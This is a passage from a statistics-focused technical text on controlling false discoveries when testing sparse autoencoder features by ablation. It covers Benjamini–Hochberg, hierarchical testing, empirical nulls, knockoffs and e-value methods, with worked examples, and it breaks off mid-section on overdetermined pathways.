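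This result may not fully carry over to SAE features. Sun assigned the real effects to random genes and notes that BH is more vulnerable when a shared factor makes the real effects vary together. Features that matter for the same behaviour plausibly respond to the same prompts, so their errors could easily vary together.

### Single lists can be far from the average

The false discovery proportion (FDP) varied a lot across Sun's datasets. Its standard deviation was 0.128, larger than its mean, and in the worst fifth of the datasets an average of 27% of the discoveries were false.

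Kanduri and colleagues studied the extreme case where every null hypothesis is true. They shuffled the group labels in real biological datasets and simulated others, then tested every feature. At a level of 0.05, BH reported no features in more than 95% of the datasets, as it should. But in some of the others, it reported as many as 20% of the features. In data on about 65 metabolites (small molecules in the body), the share sometimes reached 85%.

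In a dictionary of 16,384 features, 20% is nearly 3,300. Even a list that long can consist entirely of false positives when correlations are strong, because one unusual sample of prompts can produce them all together.

Sign-flipping can show how serious this problem is in a particular study, provided that each flip reverses a prompt's differences for all features at once. This preserves the correlations between features while removing any consistent effect. Running BH on many flipped copies of the data shows how often it selects a long list of features when none has a consistent effect.

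The same copies also give a cutoff that controls the FWER. The researcher records the largest standardised average in each copy and uses the 95th percentile of these values as the cutoff. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed this approach, which requires the differences for irrelevant features to be jointly symmetric around zero. Its advantage over Bonferroni is greatest when many features are similar. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* points out that adding an exact duplicate of a test makes Holm stricter without adding any information. A duplicate feature doesn't change the largest value in any copy, so the sign-flip cutoff stays the same.

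### Choosing the family

Every error rate applies to a family of tests, and there is no agreed way to define one for ablation studies. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists methods for testing circuits while screening thousands of neurons among the things statisticians could still develop. In the meantime, interpretability studies make very different choices:

- *VFUSE* (2026), which looks for features associated with virulence in protein models, applies BH to all 12,288 features of an SAE.
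- Guo and colleagues apply it within each task.
- *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) corrects over 18 combinations of six models and three types of intervention.
- *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) corrects over all 95 of its confirmatory tests, of which 63 remain significant.

These choices can change the result considerably. In the worked example, adding two irrelevant features with p-values near 1 shortens the BH list from eight features to five.

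Splitting a study into many small families of tests can produce many lists that contain only false positives. Suppose no feature in Gemma-2-2B matters for any of 11 tasks, and a researcher runs BH at a 5% FDR level separately for each task in each of the 26 layers. Each of the 286 resulting lists has about a 5% chance of containing any features, so about 14 will, and all of those features will be false positives. The FDR is 5% within each family, but if the researcher reports only the layers with findings, every reported finding will be false.

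Testing all layers as a single large family has a different problem, which is that every discovery in one layer can be false even when few are false overall. Suppose two layers have 16,384 features each, 2,000 features in the first have real effects and extremely small p-values, and no other feature in either layer has an effect. BH over both layers gives a cutoff of about 0.0032, which admits about 46 false features from the first layer and 52 from the second. Only 4.7% of the combined list is false, but that includes every feature listed from the second layer.

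The family should therefore match the list that readers will interpret as one result. If that list shows which features in layer 12 matter for subject–verb agreement, the family is all the features tested in that layer for that task. A claim about which layers contain relevant features also needs a correction over layers. A correction over layers, such as the one Cho and colleagues used, doesn't control errors for individual features.

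### Testing in stages

Hierarchical testing handles both kinds of claim. A procedure that Benjamini and Bogomolov published in 2014 works as follows when the families are layers:

1. For each layer, combine the p-values into one for the null hypothesis that none of its features matters. The Simes method uses the smallest value of $m\,p_{(k)}/k$.
2. Run BH on the layers' combined p-values to select layers.
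3. Run BH on the features within each selected layer, at $\alpha$ times the share of layers selected.

If 4 of 26 layers pass, the level for individual features is $0.05 \times 4/26 \approx 0.0077$. This controls the expected average FDP over the selected layers. The main proof assumes that p-values from different layers are independent, which isn't true if the layers share prompts.

The main risk of testing in stages is that an early miss rules out the later tests that depend on it. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) tests whether suppressing a group of neurons in a small network changes another neuron. It tests a larger group only if all the smaller groups inside it have passed, with a Bonferroni correction for each group size. The correction occasionally removed links between pairs of neurons, which considerably reduced the number of larger groups.

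A feature may also have several p-values, for example one from zero ablation and one from mean ablation. If the claim requires both effects, the researcher can use the larger p-value and then run BH over the features. If either effect is enough, the researcher has to double the smaller p-value before running BH.

Directional claims don't always require a stricter FDR level. *On Stepwise Control of Directional Errors under Independence and Some Dependence* (2016) runs BH once for increases and once for decreases, each at level $\alpha$. Under positive dependence, the FDR of the combined list is still at most $\alpha$, because only one of the two directional null hypotheses can be true for each feature.

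### Keeping the family small

Often the best way to limit the correction is to run fewer tests. *Refit the Probe* applies Holm to only eight primary ablation tests. Its 500 random directions allow p-values as low as 0.002, below Holm's first cutoff of 0.00625. With more than 25 tests, the first cutoff would be lower than the smallest possible p-value.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranked 144 attention heads on one part of the data and used the rest to test the average effect of the top five. That average effect exceeded the effects of matched controls with a p-value of 0.001, based on 1,000 control draws. Testing all 144 heads separately with Bonferroni would have required p-values below 0.00035, which 1,000 draws can't produce. However, testing the five heads as a group doesn't show which of them matter.

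### A false discovery rate for features is not one for mechanisms

Suppose a list contains 100 features. Five are false positives, and the other 95 are near-copies of each other that all reflect one real mechanism. Only 5% of the features are false, but the list points to six mechanisms, and five of those (83%) don't exist.

BH produces a list like this on average if a dictionary of 16,384 features contains 95 near-copies with extremely small p-values and no other relevant features. The near-copies represent one mechanism but count as 95 discoveries, which raises the cutoff to about 0.0003, and about five of the 16,289 irrelevant features fall below it by chance. If a single feature had represented the mechanism, the list would have contained a false positive only about one time in ten.

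Justin Chumbley and Karl Friston described the same problem in brain imaging in 2009. In their example, a scan reports activity in 100 voxels, the small cubes that make up the image. Of these, 95 belong to one truly active region and five are false positives scattered elsewhere, so five of the six reported regions are false. They proposed controlling the FDR over peaks or clusters instead of voxels.

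SAE training can produce near-copies by splitting one concept into several features with similar directions. A larger dictionary may split it further, so the number of significant features partly reflects the size of the SAE. One remedy is to group features by the similarity of their directions or firing patterns, ablate each group together and run BH over the groups. The grouping must not use the effects under test. Features have no natural equivalent of a brain region, so the number of mechanisms will depend on how similar two features must be to count as one.

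### Estimating the null distribution from the data

All of these procedures assume that the p-values of irrelevant features are correct. Bradley Efron argued that large studies can check this, because thousands of tests reveal what the distribution of irrelevant results looks like. His starting point is a mixture model for the test statistics:

$$f(z) = \pi_0 f_0(z) + (1-\pi_0) f_1(z)$$

Here $f$ is the distribution of all z-scores, $f_0$ is the distribution for true nulls, $f_1$ is the distribution for real effects, and $\pi_0$ is the share of true nulls. In theory $f_0$ is the standard normal distribution. Efron's empirical null method instead estimates the mean and standard deviation of $f_0$ from the centre of the observed z-scores, where most results should come from true nulls.

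Suppose the central part of a dictionary's z-scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, perhaps because the tests ignored clustering. If almost all of the 16,384 features are irrelevant, about 0.5 of them should exceed $z = 4$ by chance under the theoretical null, compared with about 63 under the empirical null. If 90 features exceed 4, the estimated share of false positives among them is 0.6% using the theoretical null and 70% using the empirical null.

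The mixture model also gives the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a feature with a particular z-score is a true null:

$$\text{fdr}(z) = \frac{\pi_0 f_0(z)}{f(z)}$$

The ordinary FDR describes a whole list of features, so strong features can keep it low even when weaker ones on the list are likely to be false discoveries. The local FDR is estimated for each feature, so it shows which ones are doubtful.

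### Calibrating with control ablations

In ablation studies, estimating an empirical null from the centre of the z-scores can make the test too strict. Nearly every feature that fires has some effect, so the centre describes the typical feature, not an irrelevant one. If many features matter, their effects widen the estimated null. Using a dictionary as its own baseline causes a similar problem.

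Control ablations give a better estimate of $f_0$. The researcher runs controls from outside the dictionary, such as size-matched directions, on the same prompts and through the same analysis. The distribution of their z-scores then replaces the theoretical null. For example:

| z-score | Features | Controls | Estimated local rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3.5 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Above 3.5 | 400 | 4 | 1% |
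| Above 3 | 480 | 24 | 5% |

This assumes equal numbers of features and controls in total, and cautiously sets $\pi_0$ to 1. The last row gives the average for the whole list. A list with an FDR of 5% can therefore include 80 features that each have about a one-in-four chance of being false.

Controls can also help estimate the FDP of a particular BH list. If $\tau = \alpha R/m$ is the p-value cutoff, Sun shows that

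$$\text{FDP} = \alpha \pi_0 \times \frac{\text{share of true nulls with } p \le \tau}{\tau}$$

This is exact under any dependence. Suppose BH at 0.05 gives a cutoff of 0.001 and the researcher has 5,000 controls. About five should fall below the cutoff. If 20 do, false positives are about four times as common as they should be, and the estimated FDP is about 20%.

In Sun's 1,000 simulated datasets, this calculation gave almost perfect estimates of the FDP when it used the actual noise, which is known only in simulations. When the noise was estimated from the z-scores, the FDP estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true values but were too high on average (0.116 against 0.080). Sun also applied the method to the 1,579 genes that BH at 0.1 had found in real leukaemia data, and estimated an FDP of 0.54.

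Controls only help if they behave like irrelevant features. Pooled CRISPR screens in genetics are a useful precedent. Researchers disable many genes or regulatory regions in one population of cells, using short RNA molecules called guides. Some guides have no target and serve as negative controls, so any effect they seem to have is an error. Barry, Wang and colleagues used these controls in their 2021 paper on SCEPTRE, a method for analysing such screens, and found that existing methods gave too many small p-values.

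They also argued against correcting all the tests by the same amount, because this overcorrects some and undercorrects others. SCEPTRE instead builds a separate null distribution for each guide-gene pair by resampling which cells received the guide. For SAE features, the equivalent is to calibrate separately for groups of features with similar firing rates and strengths.

### The case against adjusting

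Some statisticians think researchers shouldn't correct for the number of tests. Kenneth Rothman, in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990), argued that corrections treat chance as the default explanation for everything in the data, which is a strange assumption for a scientist studying nature. Corrections reduce false positives but also cause researchers to miss more real effects, and Rothman thought researchers should be willing to follow leads that turn out to be wrong.

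This argument works well for exploration. If a researcher plans to retest the candidates on new prompts, a lenient cutoff makes sense in the first round, because a feature missed there is lost for good, while a false positive requires only some extra computation.

Rothman's argument is much less convincing for a final list of features. His field was epidemiology, where researchers often have a reason to suspect each exposure they study. For most of the 16,384 features in a dictionary, there is no prior reason to expect an effect on a particular behaviour, and an uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 would admit about 800 irrelevant ones. His objection to treating chance as the default explanation also applies mainly to the FWER. BH doesn't assume that all the null hypotheses are true, and its cutoff becomes more lenient when there are many small p-values, which are evidence that some of the nulls are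 false.

Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima proposed an alternative in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012). They fit all the effects together in a multilevel model, which pulls noisy estimates towards the overall average. If the true effects are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau_\theta$, and an estimate $\bar d_i$ has standard error $s$, the adjusted estimate is

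$$\hat\theta_i = \mu + \frac{\tau_\theta^2}{\tau_\theta^2 + s^2}\,(\bar d_i - \mu)$$

In the earlier example with 16,384 irrelevant features, the largest estimate was about 0.12 logits, with a standard error of 0.03. If the estimated distribution of true effects has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the model shrinks this estimate to 0.012, with a 95% interval from about −0.007 to 0.031. The interval includes zero, so the feature no longer counts as a discovery, even without a p-value correction. The researcher also gets a more realistic effect size, which is an advantage when the claim is about a minimum effect.

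However, the result depends on the assumed distribution of true effects. If most features have almost no effect and a few have large ones, a normal distribution fits badly. In the example, it would shrink a real effect of 0.5 to 0.05. A mixture with a narrow peak near zero and a long tail would work better, but that is close to Efron's model, and the probability that a feature belongs to the peak is much like a local false discovery rate. The simple version also treats errors as independent, so shared prompts cause problems here too. An unusual sample of prompts can make the true effects seem more spread out than they are, and the model will then shrink false effects too little.

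## Selecting features with knockoffs and e-values

All the procedures so far need a small p-value for each feature, which can take thousands of control ablations per feature. Two newer methods control the FDR without p-values. The knockoff method gives each feature one synthetic copy and counts how often copies look more important than their originals. The e-value method measures evidence as the winnings from a bet. Researchers have tried both on SAE features, but with very different null hypotheses.

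### How knockoffs work

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, proposed Model-X knockoffs for problems such as finding which of many thousands of genetic variants are related to a disease. The data consist of features $X_1, \dots, X_m$ and a label $Y$. A feature is null if it gives no information about $Y$ once the other features are known.

This differs from having no correlation with the label. Suppose the features are two fair coins, and the label is 1 when they land differently. Neither coin is correlated with the label, but together they determine it, so neither is null. Conversely, a feature is null if it correlates with the label only because it tends to fire alongside an informative feature.

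The method has three steps:

1. Create a knockoff $\tilde X_j$ of every feature without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged, so the knockoffs have the same correlations as the originals.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the features and knockoffs together. Compare the size of each feature's coefficient with the size of its knockoff's: $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
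3. Report the features whose $W_j$ is at least some threshold $\tau$.

A knockoff adds no information about the label, so a feature with a much larger coefficient than its knockoff probably does. For a null feature, the two are interchangeable. Candès and colleagues proved that the signs of the null features' statistics are then independent coin flips, whatever the sizes of the statistics. About as many null features should therefore lie above $t$ as below $-t$, and the researcher can count the second group. The knockoff+ rule uses the smallest threshold that satisfies

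$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

The left side is a cautious estimate of the share of false positives, and $q$ is the target FDR. Here is an invented example with $q = 0.1$:

| Threshold $t$ | Features at or above $t$ | Features at or below $-t$ | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 15 | 0 | 6.7% |
| 0.30 | 18 | 1 | 11.1% |
| 0.25 | 24 | 1 | 8.3% |
| 0.20 | 30 | 3 | 13.3% |

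If no lower threshold passes, the rule picks 0.25 and reports 24 features.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, knockoff+ can only report a list of at least $1/q$ features, even when no statistics are negative. The minimum is 10 features at $q = 0.1$ and 20 at $q = 0.05$, so knockoff+ can't report one feature on its own, however strong the evidence for it.

### A knockoff test of sentiment features

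Enkhbayar applied this method to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using an SAE with 32,768 features at one layer. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation, so that there were far fewer features than sentences, and then fitted a logistic regression to those features and their knockoffs. The regression used a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero.

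At $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The knockoff+ formula adds one to the number of features with a statistic of −0.158 or lower, divides by 129, and requires the result to be at most 0.1. At most 11 features therefore had such a statistic (12/129 = 9.3%).

The labels come from people's judgements of the reviews, not from Pythia-70M's predictions. A feature that fires on the word "boring" would help predict a negative review even if the model never used that feature. The null hypothesis therefore concerns association with a label, and rejecting it is not evidence that ablating the feature would change the model's output. Enkhbayar acknowledges this and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

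Restricting the analysis to 512 features also changes the null hypothesis, because "all the other features" now means the other 511. Suppose an informative feature fires too rarely to be among the 512, and a more active feature often fires alongside it. The active feature is null in the full dictionary but not in the reduced one, so the method can report it because of the missing feature's information and still be correct under the reduced null hypothesis.

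### What the guarantee requires

Knockoffs need no model of how the label depends on the features, but the researcher must know the features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar writes that the approach makes "no assumptions about feature independence or normality", yet according to the abstract, the guarantee relies on a Gaussian surrogate for that distribution. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the activations were jointly normal.

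SAE activations are far from normally distributed. A sparse feature is exactly zero on most inputs and never negative, while its Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The two have the same mean and the same linear correlations with other features, but that doesn't make them interchangeable.

An example from Candès and colleagues shows how this can produce false positives. Let $X_1$ follow a normal distribution, and let $X_2$ be 1 when $X_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the log-odds of the label be $X_1 + X_2$. Since $X_1$ determines $X_2$, the second feature adds no information, so it is null. A correct knockoff of $X_2$ would have to be identical to it, so neither would be more useful in the regression. A Gaussian knockoff isn't identical, because it reproduces only the linear part of the relationship with $X_1$. The real $X_2$ is then more useful in the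 regression than its knockoff, and $W_2$ tends to be positive even though the feature is null. Something similar could happen with two SAE features that fire on the same words, one with varying strength and the other with nearly constant strength.

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) proved in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the possible inflation of the FDR is proportional to the error in the estimated distribution of each feature given the others. They also note that matching only means and covariances can fail to control the FDR when the true distribution is heavy-tailed, as it usually is for sparse features. Their bounds describe the worst case, so the actual FDR may be much lower.

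*ARK* (2023) points out that earlier guarantees of this kind also require the researcher to estimate the feature distribution on separate data from those used for selection. Enkhbayar used the same 4,096 sentences for both. This would be easy to fix, because estimating the distribution doesn't require labels and unlabelled text is practically unlimited. With enough text, a researcher could also train a generative model to produce sparse, nonnegative knockoffs. Barber and colleagues likewise describe genetics as a good application because researchers have genetic data on far more people than they have disease labels for.

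The Gaussian construction can also reduce power. It gives each feature and its knockoff a covariance equal to the feature's variance minus a number $s$. In the simple version that Enkhbayar used, $s$ is the same for all features and can't exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is close to zero when some combination of features barely varies. If the smallest eigenvalue is 0.002, then $s$ is at most 0.004, and a feature with variance 1 has a correlation of at least 0.996 with its knockoff, so the regression can hardly separate their effects. Candès and colleagues warn that this version has very low power with many features, and developed alternatives that let $s$ vary between features.

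### Reading the W statistics

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that 75% are noise or spurious correlations. But failing to select a feature doesn't show that it is null, and the study's own numbers are evidence that more features are informative than the 129 it selected. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were negative or zero. If the knockoffs are valid, null features are equally likely to have positive and negative statistics, so at most about 180 of the positive ones should come from null features. That leaves at least 152 informative features, give or take about 19. The selected list probably contains fewer than 129 informative features, because some of those selected are likely to be false positives.

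The sign count is also better evidence of a real signal than the paper's two measures of separation. The average statistic of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute statistic of the others, and the standardised difference between the two groups (Cohen's $d$) was 1.79. But splitting any set of numbers at a threshold guarantees some separation. Selecting the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.0 and a Cohen's $d$ of about 2.7, larger than the 1.79 in the study.

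The paper also interprets strongly negative statistics (the lowest was −0.445) as a sign that a feature encodes a misleading pattern. But the method relies on null features having negative statistics half the time. The few features far below zero are there by chance, and knockoff+ uses them to estimate how many null features have similarly large positive statistics.

Finally, the regression classified 77.4% of the sentences correctly, but it was fitted to those same sentences. The paper attributes this accuracy to the selected features in one place and to all the features and knockoffs in another. The difference matters because an ordinary least-squares classifier would fit 4,096 random labels with about 72% accuracy using 1,024 random inputs, but with only about 57% using 129. The penalty in the study's regression reduces this overfitting by an unknown amount, so the accuracy should be measured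 on new sentences.

### Evidence as a bet

An e-value is a nonnegative number that measures evidence against a null hypothesis and has an expected value of at most 1 when that hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a $1 bet that doesn't make money on average if the null hypothesis is true, so a payout of $100 is strong evidence against the null hypothesis.

Paired ablations provide a natural series of bets. Suppose the null hypothesis is that on each new prompt, ablating the feature is no more likely than ablating its control to do the greater damage. The test then works as follows:

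1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. Before looking at a prompt's result, choose a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which is the share of the capital to bet on the feature.
3. Ablate the feature and the control. If the feature did more damage, multiply the capital by $1 + \lambda$. If the control did, multiply it by $1 - \lambda$. If they tie, leave it unchanged.
4. Continue with the next prompt or stop. The capital at that point is the e-value.

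When the null hypothesis is true, no round increases the capital on average, whatever the stake. The stake can depend on earlier results but not on the result being bet on.

In the coin-toss example, the feature did more damage on 62 of 100 prompts, which gave a p-value of 0.01. With a stake of 0.2, the final capital is $1.2^{62} \times 0.8^{38} \approx 17$. With a stake of 0.5, it is only 0.3, because the bets were too large for such a small advantage. Researchers who don't know which stake to use can divide the starting capital among several, since an average of e-values is also an e-value.

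Ville's inequality turns the capital into a test, because if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the capital has to reach 20. If it did so with a probability above 1/20, someone who stopped at that moment would have more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. A final value of 17 isn't quite significant, although the ordinary p-value of 0.01 is.

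In exchange for this loss of power, the researcher can stop at any time. With an ordinary two-sided test at 0.05, a researcher who checks the result at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant one has about a 19% chance of a false positive. With e-values, the researcher can check after every prompt without increasing the error rate. If the evidence is promising but too weak, the researcher can also collect more prompts and keep multiplying. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid, and a series of e-values that allows this is an e-process.

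Betting still requires independent units. To test a claim about new sentence templates, the researcher should make one bet per template. Betting on 50 prompts from the same template could make the capital grow enormously, even though the prompts provide close to a single observation.

### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted BH to e-values. Their e-BH rule sorts the $m$ e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

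$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{m}{k\alpha}$$

and reports the first $k$ features. This is the same as running BH on the numbers $1/e$. The advantage is that e-BH controls the FDR however the features' results depend on each other, without the factor of 10.3 that the general correction for p-values requires with 16,384 tests.

The proof is short enough to give in full. Let $R$ be the number of features on the list. A null feature is on the list only if its e-value is at least $m/(\alpha R)$, and each false positive adds $1/R$ to the false share. So

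$$\text{FDR} = \sum_{i\ \text{null}} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{e_i \ge m/(\alpha R)\}}{R}\right] \le \sum_{i\ \text{null}} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{R} \cdot \frac{\alpha R\, e_i}{m}\right] = \frac{\alpha}{m} \sum_{i\ \text{null}} \mathbb{E}[e_i] \le \alpha$$

The inequality in the middle holds because any e-value that passes the threshold, divided by that threshold, is at least 1. The length of the list, $R$, then cancels, so dependence between features can't affect the result, since it could do so only through $R$. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the last step needs only the sum of the expected null e-values to be at most $m$, so a few can exceed 1 if others are far enough below 1.

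The same argument lets researchers use judgement to shorten the list. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the FDR guarantee holds for any set of $S$ features whose e-values all exceed $m/(S\alpha)$, and that p-values have no analogous property. Researchers can drop features whose labels look implausible, as long as the rest meet the higher threshold for a shorter list. The guarantee also holds for e-processes stopped at any time, even if researchers used earlier results to choose which features to test further.

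The e-BH procedure is often too cautious. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the procedure's actual FDR is often far below the target, which reduces power. One source of slack is the inequality in the middle of the proof, where an e-value just below the threshold counts for nothing and any excess above the threshold is wasted.

### Six features for completing a name

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, poster at ICML's *Hypothesis Testing Workshop*, 2026) applied e-BH to SAE features. For each of 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small, Khera built an e-process from paired ablations on the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the procedure selected six features, and published descriptions of five of them fit the task.

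With 89 candidates, a lone discovery would need an e-value of at least $89/0.05 = 1{,}780$, while six discoveries need only $89/(6 \times 0.05) \approx 297$ each. All six features must have reached 297, and the seventh-largest e-value must have been below 254, because otherwise there would have been a seventh discovery. If the bets were like those described above, with a stake of 0.5 and no losses, a feature would reach 297 after 15 prompts and 1,780 after 19. For a whole dictionary of 16,384 features, six discoveries would need e-values of about 54,600 each.

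The small family is valid only if the candidates were chosen independently of the ablation results. Otherwise, the expected null e-values could exceed 1.

Khera describes the property under test as a "causal necessity criterion". Necessity would ordinarily mean that the model can't do the task without the feature, which is a much stronger claim than that ablating the feature does more damage than ablating a control. *From Correlation to Cause* suggests that the stronger claim is false for many features in this task. GPT-2 small was still correct on 98% of prompts after 15 of the paper's name features were removed at once, even though removing a single one measurably lowered the model's preference for the right name. The paper calls such features "contributory rather than necessary".

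The poster also compares e-BH with knockoffs based on a Gaussian fit, which selected none of the 89 features. This comparison is weak for two reasons. First, knockoffs test whether a feature is associated with a label, so the two methods could disagree even if both worked perfectly. Second, if Khera used the knockoff+ rule at the same level of 0.05, it could only have selected either no features or at least 20, so it could not have produced a list of six however good the Gaussian fit was.

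On a synthetic task where the relevant features are known, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it found features in proportion to their effect sizes. Ten runs are too few to verify the error rate, because a method that made a false discovery in 5% of runs would have a 60% chance of making none in ten. The argument for FDR control depends on the proof, and the simulation is mainly a check that the code works.

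### Intervals that allow repeated looks

A test gives a yes-or-no answer, but researchers usually also want to know how large an effect is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same betting idea to construct confidence intervals. The researcher specifies the distribution of inputs and interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 whose average is the quantity of interest. The method then produces a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every observation. With probability at least 95%, all of these intervals contain the true average.

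The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of $n$ scores between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. Asiaee divides the allowed error probability $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes, giving $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ to size $n$. The interval extends

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the observed average. With 2,000 observations this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a Hoeffding interval that allows only one look. Neither version takes into account how much the scores vary, which makes both very wide when the scores are nearly all the same.

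The betting version tests every possible value $\mu$ of the average. For each one it runs a bet with capital

$$K_n(\mu) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - \mu)\big)$$

where $Y_t$ is the score on observation $t$. If $\mu$ is the true average, this is a fair game. The interval contains all the values for which the capital is still below $1/\delta$, which is 20 for 95% confidence. When the scores vary little, wrong values of $\mu$ lead to steady winnings, so the method rules them out quickly.

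Asiaee tested both versions on two kinds of claim. The first was that a simplified network for recognising handwritten digits responds to interventions as the original does. The second was that restoring a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small recovers most of its preference for the right name on corrupted prompts. The numbers of observations needed to confirm these claims were:

| Claim | Hoeffding | Betting |
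|---|---|---|
| Simplified network agrees in at least 90% of tests | 1,141 | 64 |
| Simplified network agrees in at least 95% of tests | 6,888 | 252 |
| 13 attention heads recover at least 90% | 1,875 | 102 |
| 13 attention heads recover at least 95% | over 2,000 | 357 |

In most of the comparisons, the Hoeffding method needed 10 to 30 times as many observations as the betting method. However, the Hoeffding method is a weak baseline, and both methods need extra observations because they allow unlimited looks at the data. A researcher who fixed the sample size in advance could confirm 90% agreement with an exact binomial test on 29 observations if the networks agreed on all of them. The betting method needed 64 even to confirm that the original network agrees with itself. This minimum comes from limiting the stake to 0.5. At that limit, each agreement increases the capital for $\mu = 0.9$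 by 5%, so it takes 62 agreements to reach 20.

The intervals did keep their coverage when checked repeatedly. In 500 simulated runs, Asiaee checked the interval after every ten observations and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The nominal 95% betting interval contained the true value in 96.6% of the runs.

The paper also shows how much a result can depend on the strength of the intervention. In the digit experiment, each intervention swapped a random selection of hidden units between two images. One simplified network agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A narrow interval around either number would be valid only for its own distribution of interventions. The result can also depend on the choice of score. In a separate comparison with 50% swaps, agreement was 0.674 by one score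 and 0.578 by another, and the intervals didn't overlap.

The method needs care in ablation studies because it requires a score with known limits, which the drop in a logit doesn't have. Asiaee suggests clipping extreme values, but this changes the estimand and can reverse the sign of the effect. In the earlier sample with 19 differences of 0.1 and one of −5, the average is −0.155. Clipping the values to the range from −1 to 1 changes the average to +0.045.

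To correct for testing many components, Asiaee recommends reporting Bonferroni-corrected intervals and names FDR control with e-values as the next step. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, Bonferroni requires a capital of 327,680 for each feature. If 100 features pass, e-BH requires about 3,277. Because capital grows exponentially with the number of prompts, this hundredfold lower requirement reduces the number needed by only about 36%.

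### Power, assumptions and cost

The three approaches differ in what they test as well as in how they control errors:

| | BH | Knockoff+ | e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim under test | Any claim with a valid p-value | Association with a label, given the other features | Any claim with a valid e-value |
| Dependence between features | Can raise the FDR | Allowed if their distribution is known | Allowed |
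| Stopping when the result looks good | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Shortest possible list at 5% | 1 feature | 20 features | 1 feature |

Suppose a feature does more damage than its control on exactly 75% of the prompts where the two differ. The number of such prompts needed to report the feature at 5% can be calculated from the coin-toss test for the two p-value methods, and from a bet with a stake of 0.5 for e-BH:

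| Discoveries | BH | Benjamini–Yekutieli | e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 89 | 45 | 57 | 58 |
| 6 of 89 | 33 | 44 | 44 |
| 1 of 16,384 | 83 | 100 | 98 |
| 100 of 16,384 | 50 | 66 | 62 |

In these examples, e-BH needs 18% to 33% more prompts than BH. It needs about as many as the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, but also allows early stopping. The comparison slightly favors e-BH because 0.5 is the best stake for a feature with this advantage. With a stake of 0.2, the last entry would rise from 62 to about 100.

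Early stopping can partly offset this disadvantage. A feature that does more damage on 90% of prompts reaches a capital of 3,277 after about 28 prompts, when the researcher can stop testing it. An irrelevant feature loses most of its capital within 30 prompts. Dropping it then reduces the chance of a later discovery but can't create a false one. In a study with a fixed sample size, both features would get as many prompts as the weakest effect of interest requires. BH is still the better choice when the sample size is fixed and the dependence between features is mild.

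Knockoffs require the least computation of these methods because they need only one pass over the labelled texts and one regression, with no ablations. Unlike BH, they have little power to select any of 95 almost identical features, since each adds little information beyond the other 94. This avoids listing 95 versions of one mechanism but may miss the mechanism altogether. Guo and colleagues point out that controlling selection errors in this way does not test the effect of an intervention. Knockoffs are therefore better suited to choosing candidate features than to confirming that they matter.

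The knockoff+ threshold could still be useful for ablations, because it requires only that null statistics have random signs. A researcher could define $W_i$ as the damage from ablating feature $i$ minus the damage from ablating one matched control. If 200 features have $W_i$ above a threshold $t$ and 9 have $W_i$ below $-t$, the estimated share of false positives among the 200 is $(1 + 9)/200 = 5\%$. This takes one control per feature instead of thousands. It works only if each irrelevant feature is interchangeable with its own control, independently of the other pairs. Controls that systematically do less damage than irrelevant features would still produce many false positives.

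## Effects that single ablations miss

Controlling the false discovery rate limits the share of irrelevant features on a list, but the list can still omit relevant ones. Some are missing because the study was too small to detect their effects. Others are missing because removing them one at a time changes nothing, even though the network uses them, so testing on more prompts wouldn't help detect them.

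### Two sufficient pathways

The simplest example comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals the input. Setting either unit to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. Setting both to 0 fixes the output at 0, which is wrong whenever the input is 1. The paper calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour.

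A's ablation effect is exactly zero, so a test that finds no effect is correct. The mistake would be to conclude that the network doesn't use A. Five different networks could all reproduce the input, and interventions separate them only in some cases:

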